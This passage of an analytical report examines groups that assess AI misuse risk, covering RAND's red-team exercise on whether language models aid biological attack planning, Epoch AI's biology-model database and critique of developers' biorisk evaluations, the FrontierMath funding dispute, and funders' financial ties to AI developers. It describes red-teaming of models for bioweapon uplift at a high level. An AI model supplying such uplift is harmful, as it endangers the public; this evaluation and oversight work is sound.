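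Hong and colleagues' trial is the best available test of the argument, and it mostly counts against the strong version. Their participants had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned, yet AI didn't raise the share who finished the core tasks. The participants preferred YouTube, as one might expect if people need to see a technique and not just read about it.

Brent and McKelvey could answer that undergraduates in an eight-week study are nothing like a fanatic who works alone for as long as it takes. That's a fair reply, and no ethical trial could recruit such people. But their conclusion then relies on a judgement about exceptional people that dialogues with a chatbot can't test.

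### New models, new authors and a new method

Mouton and colleagues had published an earlier report with the same title in October 2023. They found, in preliminary work, that AI could generate concerning text, and said its practical effect needed more research. The 2025 paper had no author in common with the first two reports, and almost everything else changed as well, so the sequence from 2023 to 2025 is not simply one institution changing its mind twice, though it could look that way.

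| | Mouton and colleagues | Brent and McKelvey |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two unnamed models, summer 2023 | Three named models from 2024 |
| Task | Planning an attack | Guidance on laboratory steps |
| Evidence | Plans by randomly assigned teams, scored by experts | Dialogues with models and historical cases |
| Comparison without AI | Yes | No |
| RAND series | Research report | Expert insights |

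The change of method probably matters most. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues measure capability, and their conclusion that risk is greater depends on their argument about tacit knowledge. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't have found "no difference". Mouton and colleagues also got troubling outputs from their models, but they compared them with what people could do with the internet alone. If they had stopped at the outputs, their 2024 report might have sounded much more like Brent and McKelvey's 2025 paper.

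Better models could still account for part of the change. In 2023, LLM A often refused to help and some teams didn't trust LLM B's answers without checking them, whereas Brent and McKelvey report that all three models they tested gave accurate guidance. Repeating the red-team exercise with the 2024 models, or putting Brent and McKelvey's questions to the 2023 models, would have shown whether that improvement affected what people could do. The second test would have been much cheaper.

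The two studies also agree on more than their titles suggest. Mouton and colleagues found that diligent readers could make substantial progress using published papers, which fits the claim that written knowledge is more useful than people assume. If so, those readers can manage without AI. The remaining disagreement is over whether a model could help people who couldn't find or understand the papers on their own make the same progress, which neither study measured.

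The 2025 paper is one of RAND's expert insights, which RAND describes as "perspectives on timely policy issues", so it should be read as the case made by Brent and McKelvey more than as a RAND position. They posted a preprint in June 2025. By the time RAND published the final version on December 31, the models it covered were no longer the leading ones, despite the word "Contemporary" in the title. If their argument is right, the newer models would strengthen their warning.

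### Whether gifts could have affected the results

RAND paid for the 2024 exercise with "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations". The report doesn't name the supporters. Coefficient Giving's April 2023 gift set up a research fund on emerging technology and security, so its money may well have helped pay for the exercise.

If so, the result counts in RAND's favour. A funder worried about AI and pandemics would have found a large effect more useful, but Mouton and colleagues reported none. Coefficient Giving later made at least two more gifts, of $6 million and $2.5 million, which suggests that the finding did not harm RAND.

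However, this null result posed little risk to RAND's funding. Mouton and colleagues warned that AI was changing quickly and recommended larger studies, so a funder could read the report as a reason to pay for more research of the same kind. A finding that the question no longer needs studying would test a donor's tolerance more, but RAND's researchers would have their own reasons not to reach it.

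### Canary

RAND's largest known commitment to testing new models is Canary, a joint project with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), donors committed about $38 million, of which METR would receive about $17 million. The remaining $21 million or so is presumably for RAND. The commitments came through the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropists and foundations based at TED, the conference organisation. RAND's *Canary* adds that RAND's discretionary research funds and unnamed "partner collaborations" support related work.

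METR studies whether models can act on their own over long tasks, while RAND concentrates on misuse. According to the Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024), the partners aim to make it possible by 2027 for any new AI system to undergo rigorous safety evaluations before release. They also plan to improve evaluation methods and share their findings with researchers and policymakers.

Canary's philanthropic funding lets it avoid the fees that tie SecureBio to the companies it assesses. But that funding doesn't entitle Canary to any access, and RAND would struggle to deliver what its donors paid for if the leading companies refused to provide it.

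The Audacious Project says both partners keep their research independent of political and commercial pressure. It also advertises their closeness to the industry, saying the teams include former AI industry experts and have evaluated models for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It made these claims while trying to raise money for the project, so they aren't a neutral assessment. The industry experience is still valuable, as is the knowledge of biology tests that Seth Donoughe will bring to RAND from SecureBio.

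Canary would be a stronger check on developers if RAND published the results for each model by name, because a developer can easily claim that an unnamed model with weak safeguards is someone else's. The 2024 exercise set a poor precedent in this respect.

### Quality review and rules on sponsors

RAND screens projects for conflicts of interest, trains staff to avoid them and requires disclosure. It commits to publishing openly and to naming the funding source for published research. It also states that its publications don't necessarily reflect the opinions of clients and sponsors.

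The phrase "Gifts from RAND supporters" barely meets the last part of the funding promise. Readers can usefully learn from it that no client commissioned the study, but not who gave the money, so they can't check a suspicion that a donor wanted a particular answer.

The reviewers of the 2024 report are easier to examine, because Mouton and colleagues thank them by name. Among those who gave detailed comments were:

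- a co-director of a RAND computing centre;
- an AI researcher at a large social media company who was also an adjunct at RAND;
- a former head of weapons testing at the US Department of Defense;
- a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University who was also an adjunct at RAND.

Several managers then checked the report. This is more review than most small nonprofits could arrange. But three of the four reviewers held positions at RAND, one worked for a company that may have had a commercial interest in AI, and none is described as a biologist. The biological expertise came from the teams and the scoring panel.

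The reviewers also missed at least one error. Mouton and colleagues write that terrorists used a biological weapon in 36 of 209,706 recorded attacks, and give this as 0.0001%. The correct figure is about 0.017%, over a hundred times higher. The error doesn't change the conclusion, because biological attacks are extremely rare either way, but it would have been serious in a risk model that multiplied by that percentage.

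RAND also says that it doesn't advocate specific policies. Matheny, its president, published an opinion article in the *Washington Post* in August 2023 titled "Here's a Simple Way to Regulate Powerful AI Models". The red-team exercise, which used models from that summer, also aimed to inform regulation. Matheny decides how to spend the gifts, and the report's acknowledgements credit him with emphasising the importance of research on AI and biological risk, so it's reasonable to assume that he cared about the subject when RAND took it up. His article isn't a RAND study, though, and holding a view on regulation doesn't make the data wrong.

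### Classified knowledge

RAND does some classified work for the US government, which could help with the parts of a risk estimate for which there is little public evidence. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, these include how many people would attempt an attack in a given year and how many the authorities would stop. Intelligence agencies know about plots that never reached a court or a newspaper. Researchers who had seen records of those plots could probably improve on guesses from published case studies.

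Outsiders would then have to take the improved numbers on trust, because they couldn't rerun the calculation and might not be able to tell a well-supported estimate from one that happened to suit the agency that supplied the files. Government clients could also get a different assessment of the danger from the one in RAND's public reports.

Mouton and colleagues avoided this problem by using no classified information and requiring no security clearances. This made the exercise less realistic, since some of the researchers who played attackers knew little about how earlier biological plots had been planned or why they failed. But another organisation with enough money and access to the models could repeat the whole exercise without asking the government for anything.

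## Epoch AI: capability data and an undisclosed sponsor

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that started in 2022, collects data on what AI models can do and how fast they are improving. Others can use this data to estimate risk, but Epoch doesn't estimate how likely an attack is or stage attack exercises as RAND has done. Its best-known product is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark unrelated to weapons. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath without the public knowing, and the dispute that followed matters for any group that builds tests with a developer's money.

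### What risk modellers can use

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, says the organization maintains databases of AI models, chips and supercomputers, publishes short analyses of trends, and runs a public dashboard of benchmark scores. He argues that most information about AI would otherwise stay with the few people who build it.

Trend data can help most with timing. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that AI would match a top team of virologists years later than it did. Forecasters who had studied how quickly models were overtaking experts on other biology tests might have made a smaller mistake. SaferAI's cyber models estimate the damage from a system that can solve a given task, but not when such a system will arrive.

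Epoch AI has also built a database of AI models in biology, commissioned by Sentinel Bio, which helped fund Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. In its report on the expanded edition, Epoch counts 1,196 models released since about September 2024. A few are general-purpose language models like GPT-5, but most are specialised tools, such as programs that design proteins or predict how easily a virus spreads. Righetti's bioterrorism model and the trials by RAND and Active Site largely leave out these specialised tools, because they are mainly about language models.

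To build it, Epoch's researchers searched academic databases and found about 34,000 candidate papers. They used language models to screen the papers and extract details from those that remained. People then reviewed the 72 models that Epoch considered notable.

Only 3.2% of the models have any documented safeguards, such as filtering outputs or excluding data on dangerous viruses from training. The share is 95% among frontier language models and 1.4% among the rest. Only 2.5% of all the models have a documented risk assessment.

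The true share of entries with safeguards may be somewhat higher than 3.2%. Epoch's staff checked every entry they reported as having safeguards, which should have removed false claims. Among the remaining entries, they gave the same check only to the notable models, so the data may still omit some safeguards that the software missed.

A risk modeller also can't treat the other 96.8% as dangerous. Nearly half the database consists of tools for engineering proteins or designing small molecules, and Epoch didn't test whether any of them would help an attacker. It didn't test whether the safeguards work either. If a developer leaves dangerous sequences out of the training data but publishes the model's weights, someone else can train the model on those sequences later.

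Epoch concludes that data limits progress in biological AI more than computing power does. The largest training runs for biology-specific models still use about a hundredth of the computing power of those for frontier models. A law that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would therefore not cover these models.

Epoch removed the information about safeguards from the public version, and researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for it. This is a sensible precaution, because the full table would show an attacker which tools have no protection. But outsiders can't check the 3.2% figure without Epoch's permission.

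### What developers' biology tests measure

Epoch has published one direct assessment of how developers test for biological risk. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined what eight developers had reported about their models. They concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but didn't rule it out.

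Their first criticism concerns benchmarks, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to the maximum on most of these benchmarks. In their view, low scores would have been reassuring, but high scores were ambiguous.

Ho and Berg consider SecureBio's VCT much more informative than the two other common benchmarks, WMDP and LAB-Bench. WMDP's questions resemble a science quiz. In one part of LAB-Bench, models must find errors that the test's makers planted in published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg thank SecureBio's Seth Donoughe for comments on their draft, so their comparison wasn't entirely independent of SecureBio, but readers can judge the reasons they give.

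They also found that developers said too little about their other tests. In Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, participants with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set its threshold for "significant additional risk" at five times that baseline, or 125%. That score is impossible if the scale stops at 100%, and Anthropic didn't say whether it does. Ho and Berg accept that some details could help attackers, but the range of a scoring scale would probably not help them.

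Skeptics of AI-enabled bioterrorism cite hands-on skill and laboratory access as obstacles, and the developers' tests barely covered either. Ho and Berg think the skeptics may overstate both obstacles, and that physical trials would be needed to find out. Hong and colleagues have since run such a trial, and its result supports Ho and Berg's caution about written tests. Ho and Berg had also predicted the trial's main weaknesses, which were its ready-made laboratory and short time limit.

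They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't exclude the danger. This is a reasonable standard for a precaution, but their analysis doesn't give modellers a probability that a novice succeeds. *AI and biological risk*, a forecast of when AI will reach dangerous capability thresholds, cites the analysis for a more modest point, Epoch's view that the VCT is more informative than its rivals.

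Four of the eight developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI) appear on Epoch's list of organisations it has worked with. The article doesn't seem especially favourable to them. Ho and Berg wrote that OpenAI's biological risk section for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than for some earlier models, and that they found no sign that xAI had tested for biological risk.

### Gifts and commissions

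Outsiders can see more of Epoch's income than of SaferAI's. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more, usually with the month and amount.

| Donor | Dates | Listed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | June 2022 to October 2026 | $47,845,707 |
| Survival & Flourishing Fund | May and October 2026 | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | January 2025 | $600,000 |
| Likith Govindaiah | January 2025 | $400,000 |
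| Leopold Aschenbrenner | January 2025 | $200,000 |
| Sentinel Bio | September 2024 and September 2025 | $165,000 |
| Girish Sastry | December 2025 | $100,000 |
| Carl Shulman | March 2023 | $100,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | December 2025 | Not given |

The amounts add up to about $50.1 million, and Coefficient Giving supplied 96% of that. One of its grants, dated October 2026, was for $22.7 million, almost half of the total. Epoch doesn't say how many years each grant covers, so dividing the total by the number of years on the list wouldn't give Epoch's annual income.

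Some of these donations look more like commissions. Epoch lists Sentinel Bio as a donor but says in its database report that Sentinel Bio commissioned the work, and Sevilla cites an earlier analysis for Sentinel Bio as an example of a paid service. Aschenbrenner gave money for a pilot of a new benchmark. A donor who pays for a particular product has more influence over what Epoch studies than one who gives general support.

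Epoch lists its work with other organisations separately and without amounts. It may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. The entries for AI developers are:

- OpenAI: developing FrontierMath in 2024/25, then a FrontierMath data audit and a tool for checking solutions to open problems in 2026;
- Google DeepMind: a joint report in 2024/25, model evaluations in 2025, and a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath in 2026;
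- xAI: model evaluations in 2025;
- Anthropic: a small pilot for a new benchmark in 2024.

Epoch has also worked with investment firms and government bodies, including the EU AI Office. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants and uses any profit mainly to subsidise its public research, so developers' fees help fund that research. Epoch says it relies mainly on donors, but without published amounts, outsiders cannot tell what share of its budget comes from the companies whose models it scores.

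Epoch also holds shares in AI and chip companies as part of a diversified portfolio, but the funding page doesn't name the companies. It invests in them to have more money if AI advances quickly, which is when it thinks its work will matter most. These investments are unlikely to affect a benchmark score, but they give Epoch a financial interest in an industry whose progress it reports on.

### How OpenAI came to pay for FrontierMath

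FrontierMath consists of original problems, most of them unpublished, that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems.

OpenAI owned the problems. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved. Epoch asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024 but received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

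More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems under signed agreements to keep them confidential, and many didn't know that OpenAI was paying. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of them believed only Epoch would use their work.

On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath. No earlier model had scored above 2%. The same day, Epoch added a sentence to its FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", without mentioning that OpenAI had most of the problems and their solutions.

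The criticism came in January 2025, after the LessWrong post drew attention to the arrangement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier, and that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians about it.

Epoch later gave an account less favourable to itself, saying that the contract didn't stop it from telling contributors that *an AI company* was the sponsor. The two accounts are compatible if the contract protected only OpenAI's name, but then Epoch could have told the mathematicians the fact that many of them would have cared about most. In June 2025, Sevilla wrote that Epoch had told only the contributors who asked.

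Besiroglu also revealed that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI had kept the agreement. Even without training on the problems, a company can run them on many experimental versions of a model and keep whichever changes raise the score. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

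The main protection was supposed to be a holdout set. Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said his team was still developing it. Glazer believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet. Montti reported that Glazer promised an "airtight" test with problems OpenAI had never seen.

The 50-problem set Epoch then described was weaker than that, because OpenAI would get the questions and only the solutions would stay private. Withholding the solutions makes direct training harder, but a company with the questions could still have its own mathematicians solve them.

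### Whether o3 earned its score

Epoch's own test of o3, in April 2025, gave a score of about 10%. Both the model and the test had changed since OpenAI reported 25%, so Epoch's result is weaker evidence against that figure than some coverage suggested, including *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025), which treated it as a contradiction. OpenAI had used a version of o3 with more computing power than the one it later released, and Epoch's test had 290 problems, compared with 180 in OpenAI's December test. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* describes the 25% figure as probably an upper bound. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's.

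Epoch's result showed that the model customers got scored much lower under Epoch's conditions than the announced 25.2%, but it neither confirmed nor disproved that figure. A similar gap appeared with o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's explanation, which lists several possible causes and adds, "We lack full insight into their methods."

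Later models offer a better check for leaks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* says that OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the test. It also had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, with their solutions. If access inflated the scores, OpenAI's models should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

| Model and part of the test | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
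|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Access can't explain that, and the most likely reason is that the held-out problems happened to be easier. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher where OpenAI had the solutions. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant. But by a rough calculation, its true score on Tiers 1–3 could be anywhere from 5 points lower to 25 points higher where OpenAI had the solutions. The results show no sign of a large leak, but they can't exclude a moderate one, and they aren't direct evidence about o3.

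Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Every company's earlier scores came from the faulty version, and the errors may have distorted results more than OpenAI's access did. The errors could also help detect leaks, because a model that kept giving the same wrong answers as the old answer key would probably have seen the key.

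### Why a mathematics dispute matters for misuse tests

The arrangement did damage, even though nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch changed a result to please it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). Sevilla himself accepts that OpenAI's exclusive access "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. If Epoch had disclosed the terms in November 2024, readers could have discounted o3's score from the start, and the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part.

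The same arrangement would be worse for a test of dangerous biology, where a developer benefits from a low score. People are suspicious of a sudden record in mathematics because developers want high scores there. Fewer people would question a low biology score that came from training the model to refuse the test's questions.

Keeping questions secret is also easier to defend in biology, where publishing them could help an attacker. But that doesn't justify withholding the sponsor's name or who holds the answers, since a group can disclose both while keeping every question private.

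Epoch could have negotiated over the ownership and secrecy, which did more harm than OpenAI's payment. Some critics would go further and say developers shouldn't pay for tests at all, but good tests are expensive, and Epoch says it approached several funders before it agreed terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's money produced a benchmark that Epoch could use on every company's models.

### Epoch's rules since the dispute

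In January 2025, Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. In June, it added that it would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them, for example by letting any company use a test for a fee. It also said it would not release a benchmark without naming its funders.

The promises about ownership and equal access apply only to new benchmarks. OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4, and it still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Epoch now discloses this on the benchmark's pages, and it gave the exact numbers when it published GPT-5.4's scores. Epoch had tested that model before its release, although Sevilla had worried in June 2025 that confidentiality agreements for such testing might prevent Epoch from sharing what it learned.

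On its current funding page, Epoch commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. It is less firm about editorial control. One of the six questions it asks before accepting a partner is whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs", but it doesn't commit there to turning down every contract without it. The question is still an improvement, since it wasn't on the list Sevilla published in June 2025. However, it covers only work that Epoch can publish, and Epoch allows exceptions to publication, such as sensitive advice to governments.

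A better benchmark design can make some of these rules less important. Epoch now has a second benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, made up of questions that mathematicians haven't solved. OpenAI paid for work on the tool that checks the solutions, but there is no answer key for it to obtain. Donoughe's proposal for biology, in which a model predicts the result of an experiment before anyone has run it, would have the same advantage.

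## The funders and people these groups share

Coefficient Giving has funded at least four of the five groups. Its listed grants to SecureBio, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), RAND and Epoch AI total about $116.5 million since 2021, though part of RAND's money went to subjects other than AI. SaferAI doesn't name its funders, so Coefficient Giving could be one of them. Several of the groups also share authors, advisers and former colleagues. When two groups reach the same conclusion, readers need to know how independent they were before counting their findings as separate evidence.

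### Who pays for what

| Group | Coefficient Giving | Other recurring funders | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | About 16% of revenue, 2023–24 | Frontier Model Forum: not published. OpenAI Foundation: a 2026 grant worth more than twice SecureBio's 2024 revenue | Not published |
| FRI | Roughly 85% of revenue, 2024 | Not published | Not published |
| SaferAI | Not published | Not published | Not published |
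| RAND | About 4% of revenue, 2023–24 | Jaan Tallinn: about 0.2% of revenue, 2025 | Not published |
| Epoch AI | 96% of listed donations, 2022–26 | Jaan Tallinn: 1.2%. Sentinel Bio: 0.3% | Not published |

These percentages aren't strictly comparable, though the differences between them are large. Most are shares of revenue, but Epoch's are shares of its large donations, which exclude fees from developers. SecureBio's 16% probably leaves out most of the $4 million grant it won in November 2024.

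Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). Coefficient Giving has sometimes offered to match other donors' gifts to help grantees reach that goal. Epoch would have needed another $45.6 million from other donors, about twenty times what they gave, to bring Coefficient Giving's share of its listed donations down to even half. Few donors to AI safety can give that much, and the largest new ones will owe their wealth to Anthropic or OpenAI. A group that tries to depend less on Coefficient Giving may therefore end up depending more on people with a stake in an AI developer.

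### Coefficient Giving and its donors

Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, contributed most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*). Grants from either organization therefore usually rest on the same people's research, although Good Ventures sometimes turns down opportunities that Coefficient Giving likes.

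Coefficient Giving concedes that it and Good Ventures supply "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money for AI safety, and asks other funders to correct the two organizations' blind spots. It also estimates that donors gave about twenty times as much to reduce climate risk, citing $9–15 billion in 2023. That implies only about $450–750 million for AI safety in 2024, so one funder's preferences can affect the whole field.

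Coefficient Giving also funds tools that these groups use. It supported Cybench, the set of security puzzles that SaferAI used to represent AI's abilities in its cyber models. SaferAI's estimates therefore depend partly on a test that Coefficient Giving helped pay for, even if SaferAI has never received a grant from it. Coefficient Giving also supported LAB-Bench, one of the biology benchmarks that Ho and Berg of Epoch found less informative than SecureBio's VCT.

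The same article cites the groups' results in its appeal for more donors. One of these is FRI's survey about SecureBio's test, in which the estimated risk of an epidemic rose fivefold, but the passage doesn't mention that Coefficient Giving funds both organisations. A reader could easily take the survey for outside confirmation of the funder's view, though it isn't improper for a funder to cite research it paid for.

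### The donors' stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz may have a large financial interest in one of the companies that these groups help to check. Longterm Wiki estimates that he owns between 0.8% and 2.5% of Anthropic, after investing $20–50 million in its first two funding rounds. It estimates that the stake was worth $3–9 billion in January 2026, and reports that he moved $500 million of it into a nonprofit vehicle in November 2025. The wiki's page is partly machine-written, so these estimates could be well off.

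KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If Moskovitz still held the same percentage, his shares would be worth between $12 billion and $37.5 billion. Even the lower figure is more than Coefficient Giving has given away in its history.

Moving shares to a nonprofit stops the donor from spending the profit on himself, but the nonprofit still benefits when Anthropic does well, because it can give away more if the shares rise. By the wiki's figures, he moved only a small part of his stake. To judge how much this matters, a reader would need to know how many shares he still owns, who controls the nonprofit's shares, and whether he has any say over grants to groups that evaluate Anthropic.

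Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He was answering a question about the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, and said he didn't think his organisation had the same personal stakes as the others involved. That may well be true of its staff, but it isn't true of its main donor if the wiki's estimates are even roughly right.

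Coefficient Giving also has a personal tie to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, and had joined Anthropic by February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He led work on the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risk.

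Karnofsky may still be on the funder's board. A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's article *Coefficient Giving* appears to list him as a director alongside Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Divesh Makan, though the list could be out of date. If it's correct, someone who writes Anthropic's safety policy also helps govern the main funder of groups whose work could show that the policy is inadequate. Recusing himself from particular grants would help, but grantees would still know he was on the board.

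Moskovitz's original fortune raises a similar question because it came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, also trains advanced models. How much this matters depends on how much of his money is still in Meta shares.

### The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio

The Frontier Model Forum passes on money from developers more directly. Its AI Safety Fund helped pay for the VCT, and SecureBio was later one of 11 recipients in a further round worth more than $5 million, an average of about $460,000 each. SecureBio's project was to test whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. The Forum says it chose from more than 100 proposals. It plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects, which gives the developers' own industry body a good deal of say over which questions researchers study.

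The fund's philanthropic donors overlap with the groups' other supporters. Jaan Tallinn contributed to the fund and has also given to Epoch and RAND, so his money has supported at least three of the five groups. The Packard Foundation also contributed to the fund and was one of three funders of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

Sentinel Bio, a smaller funder in this group, helped pay for that trial and commissioned Epoch's database of biological AI models. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes it as a nonprofit committed to preventing pandemics. That description doesn't show whether Sentinel Bio is a separate source of money or relies on a larger donor already in the table.

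Before the trial, the Forum promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and national security experts would review the results and decide when to release them. Two of the study's funders had representatives on the board, so it wasn't independent, even though those representatives couldn't outvote the other members.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has the closest tie to a developer of any funder here. It owned 26% of OpenAI's business when the company restructured in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. It also has a warrant that gives it significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI writes that this positions the foundation to be the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

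Much of this wealth exists only on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so the amount the foundation can give away depends on OpenAI's share price. The foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, and has promised $25 billion in the longer term for curing diseases and for AI resilience, its programme on the risks of advanced AI. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) lists support for independent testing and evaluations as part of that programme.

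Seven of the eight foundation directors OpenAI listed after the restructuring, including chief executive Sam Altman, also had a vote on the company's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends company board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised that a second director would have the same arrangement within a year. The foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on those terms, possibly to keep that promise. But the foundation says David Vélez and Robin Vince have joined both boards, so the overlap remains large.

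Orson Aguilar, who helps lead a coalition of nonprofits that monitors OpenAI, asked whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Chronicle also reports that OpenAI subpoenaed some of its nonprofit critics during litigation over the restructuring. A small evaluator could reasonably consider that before applying for a grant.

The foundation's control of the company also gives it reasons to want accurate tests. Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) notes that the safety committee can require fixes before a model's release, or delay it. Directors with that power need to know what a model can do, and could use an outside report to overrule the company's managers. A flattering report wouldn't help them do that. But most of these directors also share responsibility for the company's commercial success, and outsiders can't tell which duty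 guided a particular grant decision.

If the foundation starts paying evaluators directly, it should publish each grant when awarding it. Zaremba wrote in June 2026 that the foundation would soon name the recipients of its resilience grants.

### Donors who work at Anthropic

Anthropic's stock market listing could make its staff some of the most important donors in this field. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares, worth another $75 billion at that price, into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to KSL, many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of this money is still to come.

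Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Only a small part of the money will go to work like that of these five groups, since donors from Anthropic also care about global health, animal welfare and politics. But philanthropists probably gave the whole field of AI safety less than a billion dollars in 2024, so even one percent of the founders' pledges would exceed a year's giving.

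Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes this alongside Anthropic's policy, which says its outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. A nonprofit that accepts cash from an employee can technically meet that rule, but if it's counting on more gifts, it still benefits when Anthropic's shares rise.

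A warning that lowered Anthropic's share price by 1% would reduce the value of the founders' pledges by about $1.1 billion. No single nonprofit would lose much of that, so the potential loss is a weak reason to withhold a finding. Fear of annoying a particular donor is probably a stronger reason.

In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, of SecureBio's Detection division, argued publicly that donations to the causes he supports would be worth more before the Anthropic money arrived than after. METR has chosen to forgo some of that money, telling Transformer that it refuses funding from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions.

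TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that if outside scrutiny comes to rely on wealth from AI shares, a crash would shrink the budget for checking AI just as the need for it grew. This is true of a crash that follows a disaster or a scandal. The argument is weaker if shares fall because AI turns out to be less capable than investors hoped, since there would then be less to worry about. Multi-year cash grants would protect evaluators in either case, if donors sold the shares first.

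Some of the money will go through Coefficient Giving, which Smith describes as a favourite of Anthropic executives. This would put professional grantmakers between the employees and the groups they support. It would also make Coefficient Giving more dependent on people at Anthropic, as it now is on Moskovitz and Tuna. Transformer also warns that billions from people who already share a worldview with their evaluators could make that worldview even more dominant. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder too, so some of the journalism about these conflicts depends on the same funder as the research.

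### People who have moved

| Person | From | To | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth Donoughe | SecureBio, director of the AI group | RAND, while still advising SecureBio | 2026 |
| Jacob Trefethen | Coefficient Giving, science and health grants | OpenAI Foundation, head of life sciences | Announced March 2026 |
| Wojciech Zaremba | OpenAI, co-founder | OpenAI Foundation, head of AI resilience | Announced March 2026 |
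| Yo Shavit | OpenAI, national security policy | OpenAI Foundation | After May 2025 |
| Anna Makanju | OpenAI, vice president | OpenAI Foundation, civil society programme | April 2026 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, co-founder | Anthropic | By February 2025 |

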